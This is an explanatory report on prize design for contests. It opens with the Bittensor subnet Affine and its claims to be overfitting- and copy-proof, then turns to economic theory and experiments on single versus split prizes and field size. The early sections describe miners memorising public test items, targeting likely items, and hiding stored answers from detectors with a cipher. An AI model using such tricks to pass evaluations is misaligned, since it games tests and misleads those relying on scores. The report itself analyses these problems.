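Affine is a Bittensor subnet that rewards improvements to AI models' reasoning. In the project's README, its developers call the contest "sybil-proof", "decoy-proof", "copy-proof" and "overfitting-proof", meaning that miners cannot gain by running several accounts, packing certain tests with models, stealing models or tuning a model to one kind of test. The trade publication TAO Daily repeated all four claims in *AFFINE (Subnet 120)*.

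The claim about Sybils depends on paying one winner, which Affine has not always done. An earlier technical guide by Affine describes a system that gives points to the best model on each combination of tests. With three kinds of test, a model would earn 1 point for winning on a single kind, 3 for each pair and 9 for all three, out of a possible 21. If Ana's model were the best all-rounder but Ben's were better on one kind of test, Ana could gain a point by entering a specialist model from a second account.

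*Champion challenge scoring (winner-takes-all)* (angosr, 2026), an April 2026 proposal by one of Affine's developers, would give the whole reward to a single champion. A challenger would have to beat the champion in ten comparisons in a row, and three losses in total, or two in a row, would end its challenge. If comparisons are independent, a challenger with an even chance in each would succeed about 0.2 percent of the time. But one that wins 80 percent of comparisons, and so is probably better than the champion, would succeed only about 27 percent of the time. Each comparison would also wait for a batch of new test results, because ten comparisons on nearly the same data would give little more evidence than one.

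By August 2026 Affine had different rules, which a competitor listed in *Affine SN120 mining harness*. Each hotkey (account) could submit only one model, ever, and a challenger's lead had to exceed both 0.02 and three standard errors (the standard error measures how much chance affects the score). Only 4 of 271 submissions had succeeded by August 8. The competitor wrote software to test models in advance for $5 to $8 each, so that "no hotkey is spent" on a model with no prospect of winning. A limit of one entry per account does not limit each person to one entry, but it makes each extra attempt cost as much as a new account.

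Affine does not try to prevent copying itself. The README tells miners to download the leading model and improve it, so the protection against plain copies is the margin by which a new entry must beat the leader. But miners can sometimes clear a small margin by combining other people's work. The maker of a later entry, *sn120 ring r34 3085*, blended the leader's model with others from the contest and measured a lead of 0.002358 when the required margin was 0.002. That margin may not be on the same scale as the earlier 0.02. Affine was on its 41st leader by August 25, according to *AFF_results*.

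Validators can also copy each other. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who read others' published scores and submit similar ones without testing any models. Bittensor offers subnets a "commit reveal" feature, which keeps new scores secret for a time.

The record on overfitting does not fully support the claim. *Affine SN120 mining harness* describes a loophole that let miners win by memorising test items. Affine closed it on August 6, 2026, and two days later nearly doubled its pool of test items, from 9,871 to 18,384. A larger pool makes memorisation harder, but miners still have a reason to try it. They cannot predict which items validators will draw for each test, but the pool is public. The maker of *affine-lab* worked with a later pool of 189,158 items, from which each test draws 1,300. They calculated each item's chance of selection so that a model could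 train most on the likeliest ones.

The operator of a similar Bittensor contest found that detection alone could not stop such methods. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a contest for AI shopping agents in which programs that did no shopping took over the leaderboard within weeks. They scored over 90 percent by recognising the public test questions and returning stored answers. When the organisers searched submissions for stored answers, some miners disguised them with a simple cipher. Comparing fingerprints blocked exact resubmissions, but miners kept adapting to the other checks. The organisers now use the public questions only to choose who qualifies for a daily race, which they decide on questions that no one has seen. In the first three races, after the organisers had removed some agents that relied on stored answers, the agents that did well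 on the public questions also did well on the hidden ones.

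## How a single prize affects effort

An organiser who can keep out duplicate entries can choose between one prize and several. Whether one large prize draws more effort than a few smaller ones depends on how quickly extra effort becomes harder, what entrants know about each other's ability, how much luck affects the ranking and how entrants feel about risk. The choice also depends on whether the organiser wants the most work in total or the best single entry.

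### Effort in the all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction with a single $100,000 prize and four equally able entrants, where each unit of effort costs $1,000, no set of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. Some entrant can always do better by changing their effort. If everyone puts in 20 units, any one of them can guarantee a win by putting in 21. If everyone puts in 100, each spends $100,000 for a one-in-four chance of winning it back. If one entrant is far ahead, they can cut back and still win, but as their lead shrinks the others have a reason to compete again.

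Entrants therefore have to be unpredictable, so in equilibrium each one picks an effort level at random. Let F(x) be the probability that an entrant spends x dollars or less on effort.

1. An entrant who spends x wins if all n − 1 rivals spend less, so the expected profit is V · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − x.
2. People choose at random only among options that are equally profitable, so this profit must be the same for every amount that entrants sometimes spend.
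3. Whoever spends the smallest of these amounts is certain to lose, so that amount must be zero, and so is the profit. The profit is therefore zero at every other amount too.

Setting the profit to zero gives F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). With four entrants, this is the cube root of x/V. An entrant spends less than $1,000 about 22 percent of the time and more than $50,000 about 21 percent of the time.

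Each entrant wins V/n on average and makes zero profit on average, so each must spend an average of V/n, which brings total effort to an average of V. The four entrants spend an average of $25,000 each and $100,000 in total.

The best entry takes one more step. All n entrants spend x or less with probability F(x)ⁿ, which is (x/V)^(n/(n−1)). The average of the highest amount is therefore

∫₀ⱽ [1 − (x/V)^(n/(n−1))] dx = V · n/(2n − 1).

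This is 0.67V for two entrants, 0.57V for four and 0.53V for ten, and it approaches half of V as more people enter.

In the running example, the organiser pays $100,000 and receives $100,000 worth of effort on average, of which about $57,000 goes into the winning entry. If the organiser can use only the best entry, the other $43,000 worth of effort is of no use to them. The winner's effort also varies a lot between contests, and in about 5 percent of them it is worth less than $10,000.

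### Several prizes for equally able entrants

Now suppose the organiser splits the $100,000. If last place still earns nothing, the same zero-profit argument applies, so the four entrants still spend $100,000 in total. If last place earns something, total effort falls. With shares of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), anyone can collect $10,000 by doing nothing, and the entrants spend only $60,000 in total.

When each unit of effort costs the same, an organiser can get the most total effort with any prize list that pays nothing for last place. But the list changes how entrants spread their effort. With three equal prizes, nobody spends more than $33,333, the most anyone can win, while with one prize, entrants sometimes spend almost $100,000.

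Each extra unit of effort is often harder than the last, because people run out of easy improvements or have to give up sleep. Economists call this a convex cost of effort. In the right half of the table below, e units of effort cost 10e² dollars, so 10 units cost $1,000, 50 units cost $25,000 and 100 units cost $100,000.

| Prizes | Total effort, constant cost per unit | Best entry, constant cost per unit | Total effort, rising cost | Best entry, rising cost |
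|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of $100,000 | 100 | 57 | 160 | 73 |
| $66,667 and $33,333 | 100 | 48 | 176 | 68 |
| Three of $33,333 | 100 | 32 | 194 | 57 |

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) proved in *Turning Up the Heat* that making prizes more unequal always discourages effort when entrants are equally able and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last (convex costs). Under these conditions, a single prize draws the least total effort of any way to divide the prize money, and equal prizes for everyone but the last-placed entrant draw the most.

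*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) reproduces the argument. Each entrant spends V/n on average, however the prize money is divided. A single prize leads entrants to "swing for the fences", which makes their effort vary more. If costs are convex, variable effort costs more than steady effort with the same average. Someone who puts in 0 units half the time and 100 units the other half spends $50,000 on average, while someone who always puts in 50 units spends $25,000. Since average spending is fixed, more variation means less average effort.

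A single prize draws the most effort when each extra unit of effort is easier than the one before, as it might be for a team that has to learn a new tool before it can do anything. Economists call these effort costs concave. A single prize works best here because the same average effort is easier to provide when it varies than when it is steady.

In the table, the single prize produces the best top entry even when costs rise. The organiser of a coding contest who will use only one program might therefore prefer a single prize, while a manager who needs all four people to work might not. Kim and colleagues also show that if entrants can choose how risky an approach to take, one prize is never worse for total effort, even with convex costs. A later section covers this.

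### Entrants with private ability

In most contests, entrants differ in ability and don't know exactly how good their rivals are. They no longer need to randomise their effort, because their rivals can't predict it. Each picks an effort that suits their own skill.

Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, found that a single prize is best for an organiser who wants the most effort if each extra unit of effort is no more burdensome to contestants than the last. If each extra unit is more burdensome, several prizes may be better.

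An example with four entrants shows why a single prize works best with constant costs. Each entrant's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An entrant with skill 1 produces one point of quality per $1,000 of effort, and an entrant with skill 0.5 produces half a point. The table shows the quality entrants produce in equilibrium.

| Skill | Points with one $100,000 prize | Points with prizes of $66,667 and $33,333 |
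|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.7 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| 0.9 | 49.2 | 32.2 |
| Average total of all four entries | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| Average best entry | 37.5 | 25.6 |

The second prize encourages entrants with a skill below two-thirds, who had little hope of coming first. But the strongest entrants try less hard because they can now win something without coming first. Their scores fall by more points than the weaker entrants' scores rise, so the total falls by about a fifth.

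Splitting the prize lowers the quality of the best entry even more. In *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) proved that among all fixed prize lists, a single prize gives the highest average quality for the best entry when costs are constant and entrants' skills are drawn independently from the same distribution. The list in the right-hand column, which the programming site TopCoder used, is their example of one that does worse.

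They also worked out how much a single-prize contest wastes. When each entrant's ability is known only to them, the best entry contains at least half of the total quality on average, however many people enter. The organiser could avoid the waste by holding an auction, as governments do for many contracts, in which bidders promise a level of quality and only the winner has to do the work. In the example, the auction would deliver 60 points on average, against 37.5 in the contest. For many common distributions of skill, a contest with a well-chosen minimum quality achieves at least half of what the best such auction would. A contest has the advantage that nobody has to enforce a promise.

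In the example too, requiring at least 20 points to win the prize raises the average best entry from 37.5 to 40 points, because entrants who might have done slightly less now make sure they qualify. But people with a skill below about 0.67 don't enter, and one time in five nobody does.

An organiser can sometimes do slightly better still by not using a fixed list of prizes. Chawla and colleagues found that if skills cluster in certain ranges, the organiser should treat some nearby scores as ties and split the prize among the tied entrants. In another example, the organiser favours one of two contestants, who wins outright with a high enough score. This raises the average best entry only from 0.396 to 0.397 of the prize, and they note that people may find such favouritism unacceptable.

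### Private ability and rising costs

Moldovanu and Sela left open exactly when several prizes are better under convex costs. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, settled it for entrants whose abilities are independent draws from one distribution. Let θ be an entrant's ability, f(θ) the density of abilities, a(θ) the effort that an entrant with this ability makes when there is one prize, and c′ the cost of one more unit of effort. One prize draws the most total effort if and only if

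J(θ) = θ / c′(a(θ)) − (1/f(θ)) ∫θ¹ f(s) / c′(a(s)) ds

never falls as θ rises.

J(θ) is the organiser's net gain from shifting a little more of the prize towards entrants of ability θ. The first term is the extra effort these entrants make. The second is the effort the organiser loses from everyone more able, since they could now get more of the prize by doing as little as a weaker entrant. If J never falls as θ rises, a dollar of prize money gains the organiser at least as much effort at a higher ability as at a lower one, so the organiser should give the whole prize to the most able entrant.

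Rising costs of effort can make this condition fail through the first term. The most able entrants already work hard, so further effort is difficult for them and more prize money raises it only a little. Zhang's example assumes that abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the cost of effort is its square. One prize is best with two, three or four entrants, but the condition fails with five or more. With ten entrants, two equal prizes would draw about 9 percent more total effort than one.

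When the condition fails, the best contest in Zhang's analysis makes the split depend on the results. The strongest entrant takes everything at some ability levels and shares the prize with rivals of similar ability at others.

Zhang also compared contests with every other way of giving away the budget, such as asking for effort only from the person who will receive the money. If the organiser has to spend the whole budget, none of them draws more total effort than the best contest. Each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, so the organiser does best when each person's effort depends only on their own ability and not on who wins. Contests meet this condition because everyone has to work before they know the result.

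### Luck in the ranking

In a noisy tournament, equally able entrants make the same effort in equilibrium, so random shocks to their scores decide who wins. Extra effort helps an entrant only if it lifts them past a rival who would otherwise finish just above. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, showed that the best way to divide prizes among the ranks depends on where in the ranking extra effort is most likely to move an entrant up.

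The hazard rate is the density of shocks at a given level divided by the probability of a shock above that level. The same calculation gives the death rate at a certain age among people who have lived that long. Adult death rates rise with age, and the hazard rate of a bell curve also rises as shocks get larger. The hazard rate falls when extreme luck is common, as with sales of books or films, where a few titles sell many times more than the rest.

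Suppose the organiser gives equal prizes to the top r of n entrants. One more unit of effort then raises an entrant's expected winnings by V/n times the average hazard rate at the (r + 1)th-highest shock. This is the second-highest shock if there is one prize, and the lowest if everyone but the last is paid. To get the most effort, the organiser should therefore award one prize if the hazard rate rises with the size of the shock, and pay everyone except the last if it falls. If the hazard rate is constant, all prize lists that give last place nothing produce the same effort.

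In one case of extreme luck, every shock is at least 1 and the chance of a shock above x is 1/x. Half the shocks are below 2, but one in a hundred is above 100. The luckiest entrant is often so far ahead that a bit more effort from the runner-up would not change who wins. Entrants are closer together near the bottom, so a bit more effort often saves someone from last place. With four entrants, splitting the prize money equally among the top three makes a bit more effort worth twice as much to an entrant as giving it all to the winner. With ten entrants, splitting it equally among the top nine makes that effort worth five times as much.

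When the hazard rate rises and then falls, the best number of prizes lies in between. For two such distributions, Drugov and Ryvkin calculated that an organiser with ten entrants should pay three prizes in one case and four or five in the other. They also proved that if good and bad luck are equally likely and equally large, fewer than half of the entrants should get a prize. With such luck, one prize is therefore always best for up to four equally able entrants.

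Their result also covers the lottery contest, because that contest is mathematically equivalent to a noisy tournament with Gumbel shocks, the kind used in this report's first numerical example. These shocks have an increasing hazard rate, so a single prize draws the most effort.

Many contests with luck also set a minimum standard. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, found that an organiser who wants the most effort should set it at a mode of performance, a score around which results cluster. A single prize is then best if the hazard rate of luck increases for shocks above the most common one. If it decreases there, the organiser should split the budget equally among everyone who passes, or draw lots among them if it cannot be split, and the entrants effectively stop competing with each other. Real contests combine standards with various prize lists. XPRIZE's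 carbon removal contest offered one prize of $50 million and three of $10 million, and required a working solution that removed 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A standard can also leave the prize unclaimed, as in the 142-mile race for driverless cars that the US defence agency DARPA ran in 2004, where the best car covered 7.32 miles.

All this assumes that luck adds to effort. In some work it multiplies effort, because a good idea is worth more to someone who develops it thoroughly. Giebe and Gürtler (2026) showed in *When is a contest "additive"?* that this difference can reverse which prize list is best. They treat luck as skill that nobody knows in advance. In their example, skill follows an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate, so the prize list makes no difference when the score is effort plus skill. If the score is effort times skill, one prize is best.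 If it is effort plus the square of skill, exceptional skill dominates the ranking and the organiser should pay everyone except the last-placed contestant.

### Why the models disagree

*Optimal contest design* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2023) explains why a single prize is best in a lottery contest and worst in an all-pay auction. A contest becomes more competitive when its prizes are more unequal or when its rule for choosing winners picks out the highest effort more reliably. Total effort is highest when competition is strong but not so strong that entrants start to randomise their effort.

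In an all-pay auction, even the slightest lead guarantees a win. This makes competition too intense, so an organiser who can change only the prizes should make them more equal. In a lottery contest, the leader often loses, and a single prize makes up for the weak link between effort and winning. Letina and colleagues let the organiser choose both the prizes and the rule for picking winners. Their best contest gives equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed entrant, and its rule favours the leader more than a lottery does but less than an all-pay auction does.

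One such rule is an all-pay auction with a cap, in which effort above a certain level does not improve an entrant's rank. Suppose the cap is 50 units for the four entrants in the earlier example, whose effort costs 10e² dollars. If the organiser offers three prizes of $33,333, all four put in exactly 50 units, at a cost of $25,000 each, and draw lots to decide who gets nothing. Nobody gains by doing more, and anyone who does less is sure to come last. Total effort is 200 units, compared with 194 for three prizes without the cap and 160 for a single prize without the cap.

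With the same cap, a single $100,000 prize would also draw 200 units, because each entrant's one-in-four chance of winning is again worth $25,000 on average. So the single prize did badly in the earlier table because the auction rewarded every small lead, not because there was only one prize. Equal prizes do better when entrants dislike risk. When entrants enjoy risk, Letina and colleagues find that one prize is best, though still with a rule of intermediate sharpness. If entering is expensive, even the lowest prize may have to be above zero for people to take part.

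A similar result holds for very large contests, such as university admissions and research funding, where the organiser gives equal prizes to a fixed share of entrants. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, compares awarding the prizes to the best performers with drawing lots among everyone who passes a threshold. Suppose a quarter of entrants can win $100,000 each, e units of effort again cost 10e² dollars, and the organiser observes effort perfectly. If the best performers win, a quarter of the entrants put in 100 units and the rest stay out, so the average is 25 units. If the organiser draws lots among everyone who puts in at least 50 units, all entrants put in 50.

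The lottery remains best when there is a little noise in the scores, as long as costs are convex and the noise has a rising hazard rate. When there is more noise, the organiser should reward the best performers, because the noise has already made small leads less valuable and a lottery would give people too little reason to work. The British Academy draws lots among the research proposals that meet its quality threshold. Funding bodies usually justify such lotteries by the difficulty of ranking proposals of similar quality, but in Valvassori Bolgè's model the case for a lottery is strongest when they can rank proposals precisely.

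### Risk aversion

So far we have assumed that entrants care only about average profit. A risk-averse entrant prefers $25,000 for certain to a one-in-four chance of $100,000, so they value a chance at a single prize at less than its average payout.

Suppose four entrants each get satisfaction from money equal to the square root of the dollar amount. A single prize of $100,000 is worth 316 units of satisfaction, and a one-in-four chance of it is worth 79. If the money is split into three prizes of $33,333, each is worth 183 units, and a three-in-four chance of one is worth 137. In an all-pay auction where effort reduces satisfaction at a constant rate, entrants compete until their average gain is zero, so the three prizes would draw about 73 percent more total effort than the single prize. If the entrants were risk-neutral, both arrangements would draw the same total effort.

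A single prize can draw more effort than a split one even when entrants are risk-averse. Drugov and colleagues cite a 1998 result by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that a single prize draws the most effort from up to four risk-neutral entrants or up to three risk-averse ones. The result applies to noisy tournaments in which luck is symmetric and small shocks are the most common. With so few entrants, each has a fair chance of winning, and the stronger incentive from a larger top prize outweighs the dislike of risk.

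Kim and colleagues list other reasons economists have found to split a prize: the contest may unfold over time, entrants may care about their later careers, and organisers may compete with each other for talent.

The table brings together the results on total effort, except where it mentions the best entry.

| Assumptions | Best prize structure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, equal known ability, constant cost per unit | Any list that gives last place nothing; one prize gives the best top entry | Kim and colleagues |
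| The same with convex costs | Equal prizes for all but the last | Fang and colleagues |
| The same with concave costs | One prize | Kim and colleagues |
| Private ability, constant or concave costs | One prize | Moldovanu and Sela |
| Private ability, constant cost per unit, only the best entry counts | One prize | Chawla and colleagues |
| Private ability, convex costs | One prize if J(θ) never falls, otherwise several of different sizes | Zhang |
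| Noisy tournament, rising hazard rate | One prize | Drugov and Ryvkin |
| Noisy tournament, falling hazard rate | Equal prizes for all but the last | Drugov and Ryvkin |
| Organiser also chooses how sharply the rule rewards effort | Equal prizes for all but the last, with a rule of intermediate sharpness | Letina and colleagues |
| Very large contest, equal prizes for a fixed share of entrants | Lottery above a threshold if there is little noise, best performers if there is more | Valvassori Bolgè |

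### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experimenters can set the cost of effort and the size of the prizes exactly, then compare what people do with the equilibrium. In *Contest Design* (2011), Roman Sheremeta did this for lottery contests, comparing a single prize with two equal prizes, two unequal prizes, and two separate smaller contests. As theory predicts for lottery contests, the single prize drew the most effort, and unequal prizes drew more than equal ones.

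But Sheremeta's subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. In the running example with constant costs, four risk-neutral entrants in a lottery contest would each spend $18,750, or $75,000 in total, and keep a combined profit of $25,000. Overspending transfers some or all of that profit to the organiser. Subjects overspent more when Sheremeta gave them more money to start with, although this should make no difference to a risk-neutral entrant. Less risk-averse subjects also overspent more. Entrants may overspend less when they have to use their own money, so an organiser may not be able to rely on it.

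Wieland Müller and Andrew Schotter tested Moldovanu and Sela's model in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (2010). On average, their subjects behaved much as the model predicts, but their effort did not rise smoothly with ability as it does in the model. Instead, subjects with low ability did little or nothing, and those with high ability worked harder than predicted. Müller and Schotter explain this split by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Weak entrants give up because they would probably lose whatever they put in, and strong ones work extra hard to avoid losing what they have already put in.

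Dropouts matter most when entry is voluntary. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (2010), Timothy Cason, William Masters and Sheremeta compared a single prize with sharing the same sum in proportion to output. Proportional sharing attracted more entrants and increased total output. Weaker people were less discouraged when they could earn something for what they achieved, and stronger people performed as well as they did for the single prize. The paper tested only sharing by output, so it doesn't show that adding a second or third prize would have the same effect.

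A manager can also choose between several small contests and one large contest based on performance over the whole period. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, predicted that one large prize at the end would produce more effort. Their experiment confirmed this, but the difference was smaller than predicted. This was partly because subjects who lost the first of two small contests worked harder in the second than winners who had made the same effort in the first, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect. With a single prize at the end, they found that falling behind intimidated subjects instead.

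Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons ran a field experiment with a large life sciences company for *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2021). Some participants competed for a single prize, and others for the same total split among the ten best entries. Entries competing for the single prize were significantly more novel, and the prize structure affected teams much more than individuals. Participants may have taken bigger risks instead of working longer, so the result doesn't show that a single prize increases effort.

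## What happens as the number of entrants grows

Most of the examples so far had four entrants, but more than 5,100 teams entered the Netflix Prize. A larger field changes how hard each entrant works, how much they all do in total, and how good the best entry is. It can raise one of these while lowering another, so the right number of entrants depends on which the organiser cares about most.

### Equally able entrants

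Suppose n equally able people enter a lottery contest for a prize of V, and each puts in e dollars' worth of effort. Ana's rivals put in R = (n − 1)e between them, and her last dollar of effort raises her expected winnings by VR/(e + R)². In equilibrium this must equal the dollar it costs her. Solving for e gives an effort of V(n − 1)/n² per person and V(n − 1)/n in total. With V = $100,000:

| Entrants | Effort per person | Total effort | Average profit per person |
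|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

Each extra entrant raises total effort but makes everyone else work less. If quality depends only on effort, the winning entry contains $25,000 worth of work with two entrants and $990 worth with 100. The decline is much smaller in the all-pay auction of the previous section, where the work in the best entry is worth more than half the prize on average, however many people enter.

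### The kind of luck matters

In a noisy tournament, the effect of extra rivals depends on how luck varies. With a prize of 1, Ryvkin and Drugov give the equilibrium condition as c′(e) = bₙ, where c′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort and

bₙ = (n − 1) ∫ F(x)ⁿ⁻² f(x) dF(x).

Here F(x) is again the probability that a shock falls at or below x, and f(x) is the shock's density. A little more effort changes the result only if Ana would otherwise have almost tied with her luckiest rival. Any of the n − 1 rivals could be the luckiest, and the other n − 2 must have had worse luck, which gives the factor F(x)ⁿ⁻². So bₙ measures how likely a little more effort is to decide the contest.

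If shocks are uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w, then bₙ = 1/w for any number of entrants. With more rivals, Ana needs a better shock to be in contention, but very good shocks are as likely as average ones. Each person therefore works as hard in a field of 100 as in a field of 2.

With Gumbel shocks, very good luck is rarer than average luck, and bₙ is proportional to (n − 1)/n², the same pattern as in the lottery contest.

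The third case is the extreme luck described in the previous section, a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, where the chance of a shock above x is 1/x. Here bₙ = 2/(n(n + 1)), which falls faster than the number of entrants rises. If e units of effort cost e²/2, each person puts in bₙ units and the total is 2/(n + 1), so total effort also falls as more people enter.

The table uses this cost and a prize of 1, with uniform shocks of width 10 and the standard Gumbel distribution.

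| Entrants | Uniform shocks | Gumbel shocks | Pareto shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 each, 0.20 in total | 0.25 each, 0.50 in total | 0.33 each, 0.67 in total |
| 10 | 0.10 each, 1.00 in total | 0.09 each, 0.90 in total | 0.018 each, 0.18 in total |
| 100 | 0.10 each, 10.0 in total | 0.0099 each, 0.99 in total | 0.0002 each, 0.02 in total |

With this cost function, total effort equals the average hazard rate at the second-highest shock. Adding entrants raises that shock on average, so total effort rises with n if the hazard rate increases with the shock and falls if it decreases. If shocks are exponential, the hazard rate is constant, so total effort doesn't depend on n.

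The condition c′(e) = bₙ describes an equilibrium only if shocks are spread out enough. With uniform shocks of width 10, effort costs each entrant 0.005 of the prize. Ryvkin and Drugov's test guarantees an equilibrium with up to 100 entrants. With 300, each entrant's expected winnings would be only about 0.0033 of the prize, so each would do better not to enter.

There is little evidence for the heavy-tailed case. Ryvkin and Drugov know of only one study, by John List and colleagues, that varied the distribution of luck. Effort per person responded to extra rivals roughly as the theory predicts, and total effort rose with the number of entrants. But all three distributions in the study had rising hazard rates, so it did not test whether total effort can fall.

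### When nobody knows the size of the field

Entrants often can't tell how many rivals they have. About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, and many were never active. In a lottery contest, this uncertainty reduces effort. If the contest is equally likely to have 2 or 10 entrants, total effort averages $70,000, compared with $83,333 when everyone knows there are 6. Ryvkin and Drugov prove that uncertainty increases effort when the random part of each entry's quality follows a Pareto distribution.

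The organiser could announce the number of entrants before people start work. This makes no difference to average effort if the cost of each extra unit of effort rises at a steady rate. Keeping the number secret leads to more effort if that cost rises faster and faster, and announcing it leads to more effort if the cost rises more and more slowly.

### More attempts at a good idea

So far luck has only affected who wins. In a design or research contest, luck also affects how good an entrant's idea is, and the organiser gets to keep the idea. Each extra entrant therefore gives the organiser another chance at a good idea, even if the others work less as a result.

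Suppose quality is effort plus luck, the cost of effort is again e²/2, and luck follows a Gumbel distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The best entry averages 1.23 with three people, falls to 1.21 with six because each person puts in less effort, and rises above the three-person level with ten. From then on, the gain from extra attempts outweighs the loss of effort.

With Pareto shocks, the median of the best shock rises from 3.4 with two entrants to about 145 with 100, while effort per person falls from 0.33 to almost nothing. An organiser should therefore keep such a contest small to get hard work, but let everyone in to get a brilliant idea.

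Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested this trade-off on TopCoder, where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The site divided the hundreds of people in each round into "rooms" of at most 20, who competed mainly against each other. Rooms of different sizes worked on the same problems, so the researchers could compare results across 9,661 contests on 645 problems. Automated tests scored every solution, so they could measure how the losers performed, not just the winner.

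When a room had more competitors, scores fell across the whole distribution, but the best score fell less than the rest. For problems that drew on a single field of knowledge, the loss of effort outweighed any gain from extra competitors. For problems that combined several fields, where it was less clear how to begin, extra competitors raised the best score. One such problem, finding the most popular person in a social network of differing ethnicities, required both graph theory and text processing.

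TopCoder's rooms weren't pure winner-takes-all contests, because several people could win money and everyone's result counted towards a public rating that employers used. The study also provides little evidence about contests with thousands of entrants, since no room had more than 20 people.

### Strong and weak entrants respond differently

When entrants differ in skill, an extra rival can make the most skilled work harder. In the previous section's example, skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each person knows only their own skill, and the highest-quality entry wins the $100,000. The table shows what happens when a fifth person joins.

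| Skill | Points with four entrants | Points with five entrants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 18.0 | 13.4 | −4.6 |
| 0.9 | 49.2 | 47.2 | −2.0 |
| 1.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | +5.0 |

When more people enter, the weakest entrants hardly change their effort, because they already had almost no chance. People in the middle cut back because their chances drop. Those near the top expect to beat most newcomers, but they have to allow for a stronger runner-up, so they work harder to stay ahead. In this example, only entrants with a skill above about 0.94 work harder. The best entry still improves, from 37.5 to 40 points on average, partly because a larger field is more likely to include somebody very good. With 100 entrants, it averages 49.5 points.

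Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, looked for this pattern among 2,775 TopCoder contestants in 755 contests from 2005 to 2007. The site assigned people to rooms at random, so the number of rivals they faced did not depend on their skill. As the number of rivals rose, most contestants did worse, the least skilled were hardly affected, and the most skilled did better. The researchers compared people of the same skill, so a rise in average skill can't explain the result here, though it might in other contests.

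*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* disputes the conclusion of a 2008 paper by Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu that everyone works less when more people enter. Strong entrants may work harder, because their best rival is likely to be better. Korpeoglu (2015) concludes that open entry is the best policy more often than earlier work had claimed.

### Competing with a superstar

One outstanding rival affects a contestant differently from a larger number of ordinary ones. Suppose Ana and one equally able rival compete in a lottery contest for $100,000, and each puts in 25 units of effort at $1,000 a unit. If the rival's effort instead costs only $250 a unit, the rival puts in 64 units and Ana cuts back to 16, because more effort would help her less than before. Her chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 percent, but she spends $9,000 less.

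Contestants may try less hard when they face a much stronger rival, which economists call the superstar effect. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown found that other professional golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round of tournaments that Tiger Woods entered. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman re-examined the evidence in 2014 and concluded that it did not support a superstar effect. Woods chose which tournaments to enter, so any comparison has to separate his effect on the other players from the difficulty of the courses he preferred.

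TopCoder allows a cleaner test because it puts coders above a certain rating in a stronger division, so two people with nearly the same rating can face very different opponents. *Motives, Gender, and Experience* used this cut-off to study 1,677 coders in 38 matches, and confirmed that people perform worse against much stronger opponents.

### Deciding whether to enter

The number of entrants depends on how many people choose to enter. Suppose entering a lottery contest costs each person $5,000 before they do any work that improves their chances. With four entrants, each expects to make $6,250 before this fee and $1,250 after it. With five, each would expect to make only $4,000 before the fee, so the fifth person stays out. If the fee fell to $50, as many as 44 people could enter without losing money on average.

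Something like this may be happening on real contest platforms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Everyone Can Submit* that competition on Kaggle and the freelancing site Freelancer rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. They argue that AI tools had made submissions much easier to produce.

In some contests, people decide only whether to enter. A travel photographer may already have the photo, and an expert answering a question online may find a good answer no harder to write than a bad one. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, study this decision when people know the quality of their entry and all face the same cost c of submitting it. They find that a single prize is never best once V is more than 2.718 times c.

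The number of entrants depends on the weakest one, who just breaks even. With one prize, this person wins only if nobody else enters. If the pool of possible entrants is large and λ of them enter on average, that has probability exp(−λ), so the expected prize is V · exp(−λ). With two prizes of V/2, the weakest entrant wins one if at most one other person enters, so the expected prize is (V/2)(1 + λ) · exp(−λ), which is larger whenever λ is above 1. Two prizes would therefore attract more entrants if a single prize would attract more than one on average, which happens exactly when V is more than 2.718c.

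The best rule splits the prize money equally among a certain number of top entrants. With V = $100,000 and c = $5,000, one prize attracts 3 entrants on average from a large pool, while 18 prizes of $5,556 attract about 12.8. An organiser who wants many good photos gains a lot from the split, but the extra entrants are all weaker than those a single prize would attract. If only the best entry matters, the 18 prizes help only when a single prize would have attracted nobody, which happens 5 percent of the time.

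The analysis is harder when entry costs differ, because someone with a brilliant entry may not submit it if their cost is too high. Ghosh and Kleinberg proved that the best entry under a single prize is still, on average, at least a third as good as the best entry under any other prize list. This holds even if the organiser knows nothing about entrants' costs or abilities.

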